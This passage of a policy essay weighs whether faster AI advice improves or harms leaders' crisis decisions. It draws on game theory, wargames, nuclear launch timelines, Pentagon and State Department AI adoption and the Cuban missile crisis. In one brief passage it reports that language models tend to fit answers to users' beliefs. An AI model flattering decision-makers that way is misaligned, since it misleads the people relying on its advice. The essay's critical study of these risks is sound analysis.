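| Missing options | No change if the list were the same |
| Lower vigilance | No change if the program's record were equally good |
| Loss of skill | Slower, if people used the program less |
| Errors shared between models | No change |

*Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes two rival accounts of how people interpret waiting for a chatbot. In one, speed makes an answer seem fluent and reliable, while in the other, delay suggests care. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) supports the second. All the answers in that experiment came from the same model, but participants took slower ones as a sign of deliberation, and their trust stayed high even when they waited 20 seconds. That wait is much shorter than 20 minutes, and the experiment did not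 involve crises, but the result gives critics no reason to think that speed makes advice more convincing.

The argument that faster advice replaces judgment is stronger when it rests on the order of events. The pathologists made their own assessments before they saw the AI output, so they had something to compare it with. A leader who gets a recommendation in the first minute may not. The finding on time stress complicates this argument, because if people anchor more when rushed, advice that arrives early and leaves 49 minutes to think could reduce anchoring.

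Faster advice gives people more time for judgment only if their organisation lets them use the time saved. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that comes from the situation, such as a missile in flight, from pressure that an organisation creates by expecting people to keep up with its machines. Their example is Israel's reported use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous sources quoted by +972 and Local Call, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and the military judged staff by how many they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Talbert notes that such reports are politically contested. If they are accurate, reviewers had less time for each decision after the system sped up, because their superiors used the time saved to produce more targets.

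This is the clearest way speed could do harm even if the advice got no worse. It applies more easily to high-volume work than to a leader facing a single decision about a port. Renic suggests using virtual reality exercises to vary how fast people must decide and observe how the quality of their decisions changes. Such exercises could help separate the effects of speed from those of bad advice.

Talbert wants to keep the delay for deliberate strikes and other decisions with irreversible consequences. He accepts that machines may have to act faster than people can against incoming missiles or a swarm of drones.

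### Human advisers have the same faults

A defender of AI advice can reply that leaders have always had advisers who anchor them, flatter them and decide what they see. People do seem to give human advice a similar weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated how much participants relied on different sources when revising a forecast. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they gave a weight of 0.55 to a human expert, 0.55 to a personal AI and 0.65 to a company's AI. The estimate for the human expert was uncertain, with a range of 0.37 to 0.71, so the difference between the expert and the company's AI may be due to chance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined an earlier experiment in which people received identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. They changed their minds in similar ways under either label.

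These were not crisis decisions, but they make it hard to argue that machine advice sways people more than human advice does. Governments are already prone to anchoring, so replacing a colonel with a program would not introduce it. It would not remove flattery either, since Johnson notes that language models tend to fit their answers to the user's beliefs.

The comparison is less reassuring when one system replaces many advisers. A colonel who dislikes naval plans affects the people he briefs, and a colleague with the opposite prejudice may correct him. A model with the same bias could push every agency that uses it in the same direction at once. But human advisers can fail together too, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when agreement among analysts was weaker evidence than it seemed. Johnson writes that the analysts knew playing down Saddam Hussein's weapons would bring a backlash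 from their superiors, which made the official consensus hard to challenge.

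## The case that rivals use up the time saved

The leader at the port gains 19 minutes from her program only if the warships still arrive at one o'clock, as the hopeful view of faster advice assumes. If the rival's commanders also get recommendations in one minute instead of 20, the ships may arrive at 12:41.

Her time to deliberate then depends on how fast both sides get advice. The figures in the table come from *D* = *T* − *A* − *E* and again allow ten minutes for carrying out her orders.

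| | Rival's advice takes 20 minutes | Rival's advice takes one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Her advice takes 20 minutes | 30 minutes to deliberate | 11 minutes |
| Her advice takes one minute | 49 minutes | 30 minutes |

Whatever the rival does, she has 19 more minutes with the program than without it, and the rival has the same reason to want one. If both sides use such programs, she is back to the 30 minutes she had when neither did. If the program's advice is also worse than her staff's, she is worse off than before, but she can't easily give up the program, because that would leave her with 11 minutes. The rival may also gain more than she does. If the rival's faster planning brings the ships half an hour earlier, she has only 19 minutes, even with her program.

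Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided badly but faster. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, repeated the question in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Scharre fears an "arms race in speed", in which armed forces automate decisions they would rather leave to people because they can't risk being slower than the enemy. Any enemy commander could share Admiral Cooper's aim of deciding faster than their opponent can react.

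### Schelling's burglar

Losing time to a rival is most dangerous when whoever acts first has an advantage. The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first.

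Schelling asked whether this kind of fear could reinforce itself even between two people who calculate sensibly. In the simplest case, he found it could not. Suppose each man knows how likely the other is to shoot for no good reason. If that chance is high enough to justify shooting, someone shoots at once. If it is too low, both know this, and neither has any further reason to fear the other.

The fear does grow if each side responds to danger by becoming more likely to attack by mistake. Schelling showed that a sensible government with an imperfect warning system may do this. Such a system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that starts to fear an attack will therefore accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real one. That makes it more likely to attack by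 mistake, which gives its rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

A simple formula, with invented numbers, illustrates how much this can add. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking even when it doesn't fear the other, and each percentage point of danger from its rival adds *k* points to that chance. The chance that either side attacks, *q*, then settles at

*q* = 0.05 / (1 − *k*).

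If *k* is 0.5, the chance doubles to 10%. If *k* is 0.8, it reaches 25%, and at 0.9 it reaches 50%.

Time to check a warning should lower *k*. A second look at the seagull makes both kinds of mistake less likely, so a government with time to look again can take a warning seriously without becoming much more likely to attack. Faster software could provide that time. But if both sides use it to react sooner, they give up the second look, and *k* may rise.

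### A game of waiting and striking

The value of *q* above which a leader prefers to strike depends on how much she stands to gain or lose. In this illustrative game, two rivals each choose to wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one rival's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 4 | 0 |
| She strikes | 3 | 1 |

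Both sides do best if both wait, so neither has a reason to strike unless it fears the other will. If the rival strikes with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average and striking is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Waiting is better as long as *q* is below 1/2.

Suppose that faster advice helps the attacker, perhaps because her forces can hit more of the rival's missiles before the rival moves them. If the payoff for striking first rises from 3 to 3.5, waiting is better only if *q* is below 1/3. If she puts the chance of an attack at 40%, she would have waited under the old payoffs but will strike under the new ones, even though she values peace as much as before and is no more suspicious of her rival.

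Speed could instead help the defender, for example by letting her scatter her aircraft before the attack arrives. If this raises the payoff for waiting and being struck from 0 to 1, waiting is better for any *q* below 1, because she does no worse if the attack comes and better if it doesn't.

Schelling gives a general rule that explains these results. Waiting is better when *q* / (1 − *q*) is smaller than the harm from wrongly attacking divided by the harm from wrongly failing to attack.

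| Effect of speed | Cost of wrongly attacking | Cost of wrongly waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | *q* < 1/2 |
| First striker gets 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | *q* < 1/3 |
| Struck side gets 1 | 1 | 0 | *q* < 1 |
| First striker gets 3.5 and struck side gets 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | *q* < 1/2 |

The effect of speed therefore depends on whether it helps the attacker or the defender more. When it helps both equally, as in the last row, the threshold doesn't change.

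Real systems often help both countries that wait and countries that strike first. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, senior American officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence. A shield that reacts quickly would protect a country that waited, but it could also protect one that had struck first, by stopping the few missiles its victim had left. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, warns that this combination of attack and defence would put pressure on a rival to use its weapons before it lost them.

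### Escalation at machine speed

Scharre compares a war that moves too fast for people to follow to the stock market. Trading programs react to each other within milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes" in which prices collapsed before anyone could step in. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar, so a "flash war" would be much harder to stop. He also thinks people are better than AI systems at following vague orders. A soldier can understand an order to defend himself without starting a war, but Scharre is not sure that an AI system would.

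The analogy is loose because a trading firm can accept many small losses in return for speed, while a government may not survive one mistaken war. Horowitz points out that leaders want to keep their options open when a conflict escalates, so they have strong reasons not to hand over control. But Work asks what they would do if keeping control meant losing.

Johnson is more concerned with inadvertent escalation, which happens when an action that one side considers harmless crosses a line that the other considers important. For example, one country might attack a command centre as part of an ordinary air campaign. If the centre also controls nuclear missiles, the other country may think the attacker is trying to disarm it. Johnson argues that shorter decision times would make the two sides react to each other much faster, leaving less time and fewer options for calming things down.

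In the warning formula, faster reactions raise the level at which the danger settles only if haste also makes each side react more strongly. If *k* is 0.5, the chance of an attack rises from 5% to 7.5%, then 8.75%, and so on towards 10%, whether each round takes a day or a minute. But a slower crisis gives diplomats more time to interrupt it.

Competition in speed could also reduce the time leaders have to decide in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz describes how a government might fear losing a fast conventional war before it had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could respond by planning to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive, or by giving local commanders authority to fire them. Officials would make these choices in peacetime, perhaps after long deliberation, but a future leader would then have almost no time to deliberate in a crisis. Horowitz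 adds that war plans already account for the possibility of rapid conventional defeat, so faster fighting would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence.

A government that overestimates how fast a rival can act may shorten its own decisions unnecessarily. According to Johnson, Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, and some worry that it could overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders less time to respond.

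Physical distance limits this competition. Scharre expects a missile exchange would still take hours and a ground invasion at least several days, because AI does little to make missiles or aircraft faster. The main exception is cyberspace, where Russian attacks have disabled Ukrainian systems within seconds. Rivals can therefore most easily use up the time saved where staff work causes most of the delay. If the warships were already sailing at full speed when their commanders got the new software, they would still reach the port at one o'clock.

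Scharre thought in 2025 that combat too fast for people to manage might be 30 or 40 years away. He expected some staff work to speed up much sooner, and thought that within five to ten years turning satellite images into artillery targets would take minutes instead of hours. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly cut the time it took to inform senior commanders by a similar amount.

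There is little evidence yet that faster technology causes nuclear escalation. The *Introduction* to the journal roundtable that includes Horowitz's article points out that new military technologies have so far not contributed to it in the war in Ukraine. But that war has moved slowly enough for leaders to debate many of their choices for weeks.

### The minutes after a missile warning

Leaders have the least time to decide after a warning of a nuclear attack. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States. One launched from a submarine closer to the coast could arrive in 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Faster advice can't change these flight times, but it could leave the president more of those minutes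 for judgment.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen in the United States between the first warning and a retaliatory launch. The last column of the table shows where faster software might help.

| Step | Time | Possible effect of faster software |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the launch | Almost instant | Little |
| Warning teams assess the data and alert senior officials | Minutes | Could shorten it |
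| Ground radars detect the missiles in flight | About 10 minutes after launch | None until the missiles come within range |
| The president hears the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes | More time if the assessment takes less |
| The command centre sends the order | About one minute | Little |
| Land-based missiles fire | As little as two minutes after the order arrives | Little |

The deadline comes from the land-based missiles. They sit in fixed silos, so a president who wants to use them must launch before incoming warheads destroy them. Nobody can recall them after launch. Retired general Michael Hayden said the system "is designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision, according to NTI's *New Interactive*.

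Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ. Knight-Boyle reports that experts expect less than ten minutes from the first notification. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to confirm an attack and launch the missiles, and concludes that at best two or three minutes remain for weighing options. If software saved two minutes, it would nearly double the time in Lewis's estimate but add only about a fifth to a ten-minute window.

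Like Horowitz, Scharre sees a legitimate case for using automation to give leaders those minutes, especially since both Washington and Moscow have received false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says AI could also improve how warning systems verify and present information.

But faster software does not make some of the best evidence arrive sooner. American procedure is to compare satellite data with radar data, because the two rely on different physical principles and are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Suppose that software lets officials alert the president four minutes after a launch instead of six. The radars will still not detect the missiles until about minute ten. The president could use the two extra minutes to question advisers while waiting for the radars, or could order a retaliatory launch two minutes earlier, on satellite data alone. Knight-Boyle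 warns that a president under this much pressure might not wait for the radars.

A rival could also move a submarine closer and cut the warning time from 30 minutes to 15. That would remove more time than any software could save.

### How leaders can keep their time

Launching land-based missiles quickly matters much less if other weapons would survive an attack. Most American nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, which an attack on the silos can't reach, so *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer requires a quick launch. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after an attack a secure second strike. In the game, it lowers the payoff for striking first. If that payoff falls from 3 to 2, waiting is better until *q* reaches 2/3.

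The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* similarly said that American forces could withstand a first attack, that the country did not rely on launching under attack, and that leaders would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, think a nuclear war would most probably grow out of a regional conflict. Leaders would have to decide, perhaps in quick succession, whether to make nuclear threats, whether to use a few weapons, and how to respond if the enemy did. Missile flight time would not set the deadline for all of these decisions, so faster staff work could help more with some of them than it would after a missile warning.

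AI might weaken this protection if it helped an attacker find hidden submarines and mobile missiles. Scharre considers a successful disarming strike extremely unlikely, because the attacker would have to locate nearly every weapon at once and shoot down whatever it missed. Horowitz adds that a mobile launcher can drive away after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives. But a government may feel vulnerable even if it isn't, and Scharre thinks this is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Horowitz expects countries with less confidence in their second strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by risky automation.

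Leaders can also choose to wait. American policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack and respond once it is clear what happened. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports the argument that a president who could not launch in haste would necessarily have time to wait for better information. But waiting has terrible consequences if the attack is real. The attack could also damage the communications a president needs to order a response, which the Arms Control Association considers acutely vulnerable.

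To reduce this risk, a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) would have the president "decide under attack", ordering a response that the military would carry out later. This addresses both errors Schelling described, since the president could answer a real attack without having to fire before anyone could confirm the warning. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the proposal because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies who depend on American protection.

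Rivals can give each other time by talking. If the leader at the port phones the rival's government and persuades it to hold its ships outside the harbour for an hour, she gains far more than the 19 minutes her program saved. Schelling noted that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. The Institute for Security and Technology is developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a crisis (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). Such a system helps only if someone answers, though, and the 2022 review reported little progress with China on crisis management.

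Agreements made in advance could help too. Horowitz proposes one on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy. Limiting speed itself would be harder, because the satellites that count missile silos can't show how long an officer spends reading a recommendation. Scharre says he doesn't know how anyone would put a speed limit on warfare. He is more hopeful about promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because a government that considers automated launch unwise has reason to avoid it whatever its rivals do.

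In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) called for military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely. He compared two countries to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a country may benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, since an enemy that is harder to surprise has less reason to strike first.

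## The case that AI advice slows decisions or changes little

At 12:01, the program at the port recommends warning shots. The defence minister asks where it got its information. The head of the navy asks whether it has been tested on warships that turned out to be escorts, and the foreign minister would rather hear from the naval attaché. At 12:20 they are still discussing the program, and the leader has no more time left to decide than if she had waited for her staff.

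The other three views of faster advice all assume that speed changes what people do. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. Leaders may spend the time saved working out whether to trust the advice, so the decision comes no sooner, or even later. Or they may listen to the advice but do what they would have done anyway.

The advice might change few decisions. Suppose the program disagrees with the leader's first opinion in three crises out of ten, and she changes her mind in half of those. The advice then alters 15% of her decisions, and some of those changes will be for the worse. People in the aircraft experiment rejected correct advice about half the time. In the other seven crises, the program could still make her act sooner by confirming her first opinion.

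### An AI adviser in a Taiwan crisis

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh, who both worked at the Carnegie Endowment, describe asking a group of technology and regional experts to work through an invented crisis in which China blockaded Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose courses of military action and explain the likely consequences.

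The experts immediately asked why the assistant recommended what it did, and they wanted an answer before they trusted its plans. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and they wanted to weigh its plans against the opinions of the people around the table.

Chivvis and Kavanagh give further reasons to expect delay. An AI system sorts information but also produces more of it, which somebody then has to weigh and authenticate. A rival's AI also adds to this work. In their scenario, a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to establish whether it was real while Congress and the public demanded a tougher response, and might have few options left by the time they disproved it. So a convincing fake could give leaders more to check while political pressure leaves them less time to do it.

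The experts also had trouble reading China's intentions. Chivvis and Kavanagh told them to suppose that China had let an AI system make some decisions without human involvement. A government might do this, and make it known, to convince a rival that it would carry out a threat. The experts could no longer tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a given move. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that real officials would tend to treat an aggressive move by such a system as deliberate, even though it might be a malfunction. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for the accidental killing of Americans when the rival's weapon was AI-enabled than when only a human operator was involved.

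Slower decisions can be better or worse. A government that takes too long may always be reacting to its rival's last move. But some of the delay in the workshop came from people asking why a plan made sense, which is part of deliberation.

The workshop also gave Chivvis and Kavanagh reasons to think AI could either relieve or worsen groupthink, a group's tendency to settle on one view and stop testing it. An assistant might propose an option nobody had raised or criticize the plan everyone liked. That would take time, though they think it might be worth it. But if the group trusted the system too much, it could converge on the system's view. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and a junior analyst might well hesitate to contradict either. So the AI's advice is only one view among several while people are unsure of the system, but the same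 group might defer to it once it has a reputation, as the critics in the previous sections fear.

Who owns the system also matters, because an AI assistant is likely to reflect the assumptions of the agency that developed it. The agencies with the most money will probably develop the best assistants. In Washington, that could mean the Department of Defense, which would then gain influence in a crisis at the State Department's expense. At the port, the foreign minister would have good reason to dispute a list from the defence ministry's program, and the dispute would use up some of the nineteen minutes.

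All of this came from a discussion in which no similar group faced the same blockade without the assistant, so the experts might have questioned an unknown human adviser for just as long. The assistant was also imaginary. A working system could have answered some of their questions in seconds, although they would also have had to check its account of its own reasoning.

### Wargames about a rival's AI

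The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, did use a comparison group. Its report *Algorithmic Stability* describes two wargames from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the government of Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival called Purple State. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups. Both received the same briefing on the crisis and the military balance, but only one learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government.

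The games therefore varied what players knew about the *rival's* AI, not the advice players received themselves, so they can't show whether an AI adviser speeds up or slows down a decision. They are still relevant to the wider claim that AI will transform how leaders behave in a crisis.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The options covered diplomacy, information, military moves and economic pressure, and ranged from level 1 (mild) to level 6 (severe). Purple, the rival, then fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third round, Purple struck Green's own early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. CSIS had scripted Purple's moves, so Purple escalated whatever the players did.

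| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 responses in round one | 10 | 4 |
| Level 3 responses in round one | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Average level in round one | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Military response in round three | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack |

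Most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, and nobody relied on military options alone. Those who didn't know about Purple's AI tried harder to reach Purple's leaders through diplomats, and some were willing to slow operations to give diplomacy time. But by the third round, the same group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hitting Purple hard enough to make it stop. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to make up for poor intelligence by striking harder.

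Players who knew about Purple's AI also discussed gaining time by attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders decide. The aim was to keep Purple from retaliating at machine speed and give people a chance to respond. This would be dangerous, and CSIS warns that blinding a rival could trigger an automatic nuclear response system like the one the Soviet Union once built.

The lack of a difference in early strategy is weak evidence that AI changes little. If CSIS split the 29 players evenly, each group had 14 or 15. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average player in one group scores higher than about 85% of the players in the other, so the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. The games also compared only rivals with known AI and rivals with unknown AI. No group faced a rival without AI, the comparison that matters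 most to sceptics.

The one significant difference needs the same caution. CSIS compared the groups on at least six measures. If the measures were independent and each had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four. The stronger response in round three makes sense as a reaction to uncertainty, but somebody should repeat the game with more players before a government plans around it. CSIS acknowledges that it had too few observations and wants future games to test more levels of AI capability, including no AI.

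### An aid or a commander

Christopher Whyte, who teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, came closer to testing AI on the decision-maker's own side. His article *Bolts from the blue* uses two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the school's summary, he compared a crisis without AI, one in which AI supported the decision, and one in which AI had the authority to make it.

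When AI was in charge of several aspects of the crisis, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis. The summary does not give the size of these effects.

The hesitation appeared when the machine had authority, so it doesn't show that the program at the port, which is only an aid, would slow decisions. The relevant finding for the leader there is that an aid made little difference. This is better evidence that AI advice changes little than that it slows decisions. It also doesn't settle whether she would decide well, because professionals who behave as usual will still make their usual mistakes.

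Whyte attributes the hesitation to accumulating uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command, and who is morally responsible. In his view, merely having seen a technology before does not remove this uncertainty. A leader may know from long use that a program reads radar tracks well and still not know who would be held responsible if a shot hit a merchant ship.

In a separate study, Whyte examined how people respond when the attacker uses AI. Almost 700 emergency managers and homeland security professionals were given a scenario in which a foreign government was interfering in an election in their country. Some were told that human hackers were responsible, others that the hackers had some help from AI, and a third group that a "strategic" AI program ran the whole operation. The VCU Wilder School reports that people in the third group tended to doubt their training, hesitate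 and ask for more intelligence, while those in the other two generally followed their training. Experience and education influenced how people responded to the AI-assisted hackers but made no difference against the strategic AI.

A small group of participants, however, took risks and pressed ahead against their training. They believed that AI could eventually replace their profession altogether. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, calls this a misplaced faith in one all-powerful technology and elsewhere compares it to the hopes people had for radio "death rays" some years before engineers used radio waves for radar. As AI systems take over more skilled work, more officials may come to share this belief and become less cautious.

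The two studies also point to different kinds of delay. Asking for more intelligence about an attacker may be sensible, particularly when nobody has seen such an attack before. Waiting for the answer would seriously harm the leader at the port only if it arrived after her time ran out. In an election campaign that lasts for months, taking a day to find out who is behind an attack could be worthwhile.

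Earlier work suggests that a small change in presentation might remove the caution. *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) describes two experiments on cyber conflict in which technical expertise helped people judge how useful and credible an AI system's input was. When participants believed that a person was also involved, expertise helped less and they became willing to act on less information. This matters because leaders will seldom get advice from a machine alone. If a colonel only reads the program's recommendation aloud, the cabinet may still treat it as the colonel's advice and skip the questions that the Carnegie experts asked.

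### Whether the caution will last

Unfamiliarity could explain much of the hesitation in these exercises. The Carnegie experts' assistant was hypothetical, so they had never used it. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that training and earlier experience with a system could determine whether it helps or harms.

The time budget for checking *n* options at *c* minutes each can include this. If the leader at the port also spends *F* minutes on questions about the program itself, her net gain is

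*G* = 19 − *nc* − *F*.

With three options at two minutes each, she is 13 minutes ahead if she already knows the program well. If she first has to spend 13 minutes asking questions about it, she gains no time, and if she spends 20, she is seven minutes behind. But she can ask most of these questions before the crisis. If she has spent a month with the program, she knows what data it uses and where it tends to go wrong, so *F* falls towards zero. That largely removes one of the sceptics' main reasons to expect delay.

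Officials are now getting that experience. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its three million personnel had used the site, and about 500,000 seemed to be using generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a higher figure, so officials may be counting different things. On either count, a large share of the people who staff a future crisis will have used such a tool at work.

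Diplomats have taken up AI almost as widely. The US State Department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*.

So far, most of this use is office work. Harper describes GenAI.mil as helping with back-office functions and other tasks, and StateChat handles sensitive but not classified information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). An official who uses a chatbot to edit a cable learns very little about whether to believe it when it recommends warning shots. But the gap between office work and crisis work is narrowing. The Pentagon plans to put the leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, and Harper also reports that more than 100,000 of its personnel use the Maven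 Smart System, which is much closer to crisis work.

The time savings users report give some support to the claim that AI changes little. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says that AI tools can reduce several days of analysis to an afternoon, but it also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which AI users saved only 5.4% of their time. StateChat's users report saving an average of two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The government's Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for StateChat, puts the savings from the tool's top uses at 20,000 hours a week, or about 19 minutes for each of 62,000 employees.

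A large time saving on one task can be a small saving overall, because most of a job consists of other tasks. Suppose a government normally takes ten working days to settle its response to a blockade, with three spent on analysis and the rest on meetings, calls to allies and waiting for replies. Doing the analysis six times faster, in half a day, would shorten the whole process by only a quarter, to seven and a half days, because a better model does little to shorten the other steps.

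How people use the saved hours is harder to establish. The fund says that State Department teams now spend more time on analysis and on building relationships, as optimists about faster advice would expect. But the fund is reporting on the success of its own investment, and the hours were saved in ordinary weeks. In a crisis, a team might spend them on the next urgent request.

More use can also create new delays. GenAI.mil now offers models from three companies, so that users can get a "first, second and third opinion", as the Air Force's Personnel Center put it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Somebody has to work out why when the models disagree, and their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they share errors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also told the conference that Harper covered that the department didn't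 have enough computing power. A system that answers in a minute when few people are using it could take longer when every headquarters is asking about the same warships.

Regular use of AI may not lead people to trust it, either. The State Department has trained about 55,000 people to use generative AI, but Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* notes that "familiarity does not necessarily mean confidence" and that employees still need to learn when to question its answers. This fits Whyte's argument that exposure alone won't change how leaders behave in a crisis.

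If officials come to trust these systems, the sceptics' case will weaken, and either of two rival views could gain support. Daily use might shorten only the questions about the program (*F*), leaving the leader at the port more time to examine the advice. Or it might also shorten the checks on each option (*c*), as the critics who fear a loss of vigilance expect, and she would decide faster partly because she checked less. To find out which is more likely, researchers could rerun the Taiwan blockade with officials who use AI every day, randomly assign half of them a working AI assistant and the rest a human staff, and record how long each group spends on the system and how long on the plan.

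## Whether more time improves crisis decisions: the Cuban missile crisis and other cases

People who are hopeful about faster AI advice assume that leaders make better decisions when they deliberate longer. Researchers can't test this by experimenting with real nuclear crises, so they have turned to history, above all the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy took about six days to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he secretly recorded many of his advisers' discussions.

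Kennedy thought the time had helped. Two months later he told television reporters that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have "chosen as prudently as we finally did". The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962) gives the remark in full. He was a politician describing his own success, so his account is worth comparing with what he and his advisers said during the crisis.

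### Thirteen days in October 1962

On Sunday 14 October an American U-2 spy plane took 928 photographs in six minutes over Cuba. By late Monday afternoon analysts had spotted Soviet medium-range missiles in the photographs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy heard the news on Tuesday morning, and shortly before noon he met the group of advisers who became known as ExComm.

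Much of that first discussion was about air strikes. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, mentioned a blockade but insisted that any strike come before the missiles were ready to fire. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, passed him a note comparing a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. But according to Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Robert Kennedy was also a leading advocate of invasion that day and wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify one. At the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, favoured an attack whether or not the missiles were ready. They would rather have done nothing than strike only the missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suggested giving the Soviet leader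 Nikita Khrushchev and Cuba's Fidel Castro 24 hours to start removing the weapons and launching a massive surprise strike if they refused.

By Saturday 20 October McNamara was arguing for a blockade. He said it would upset allies least and would avoid both a surprise attack contrary to American tradition and a sudden move that might provoke the Soviet Union into a wider war. Kennedy replied that more missiles would become operational in the meantime, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026).

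On Sunday Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, whose Air Force command would have carried out the strike, what it could achieve. Sweeney wanted 150 more planes to attack the missiles and 500 for the whole strike, including airfields and air defences. McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that a strike was not certain to destroy every missile, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*. The head of the Air Force put the chance of hitting the known targets at 90 percent, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

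The unknown targets were a bigger problem. Officials assumed that Cuba had about 48 missiles but had found only about 30, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. If the planes had destroyed 90% of the known missiles, they would have hit 27 of the 48, or 56%. Some of the other 21 may have been spares that needed a working launcher, but Kennedy could not count on that.

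Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a quarantine, and announced it on television on Monday evening. On Wednesday ExComm heard that Soviet ships had stopped short of the quarantine line, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, reportedly said that the other side had "just blinked". Dobbs found that Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than 24 hours earlier.

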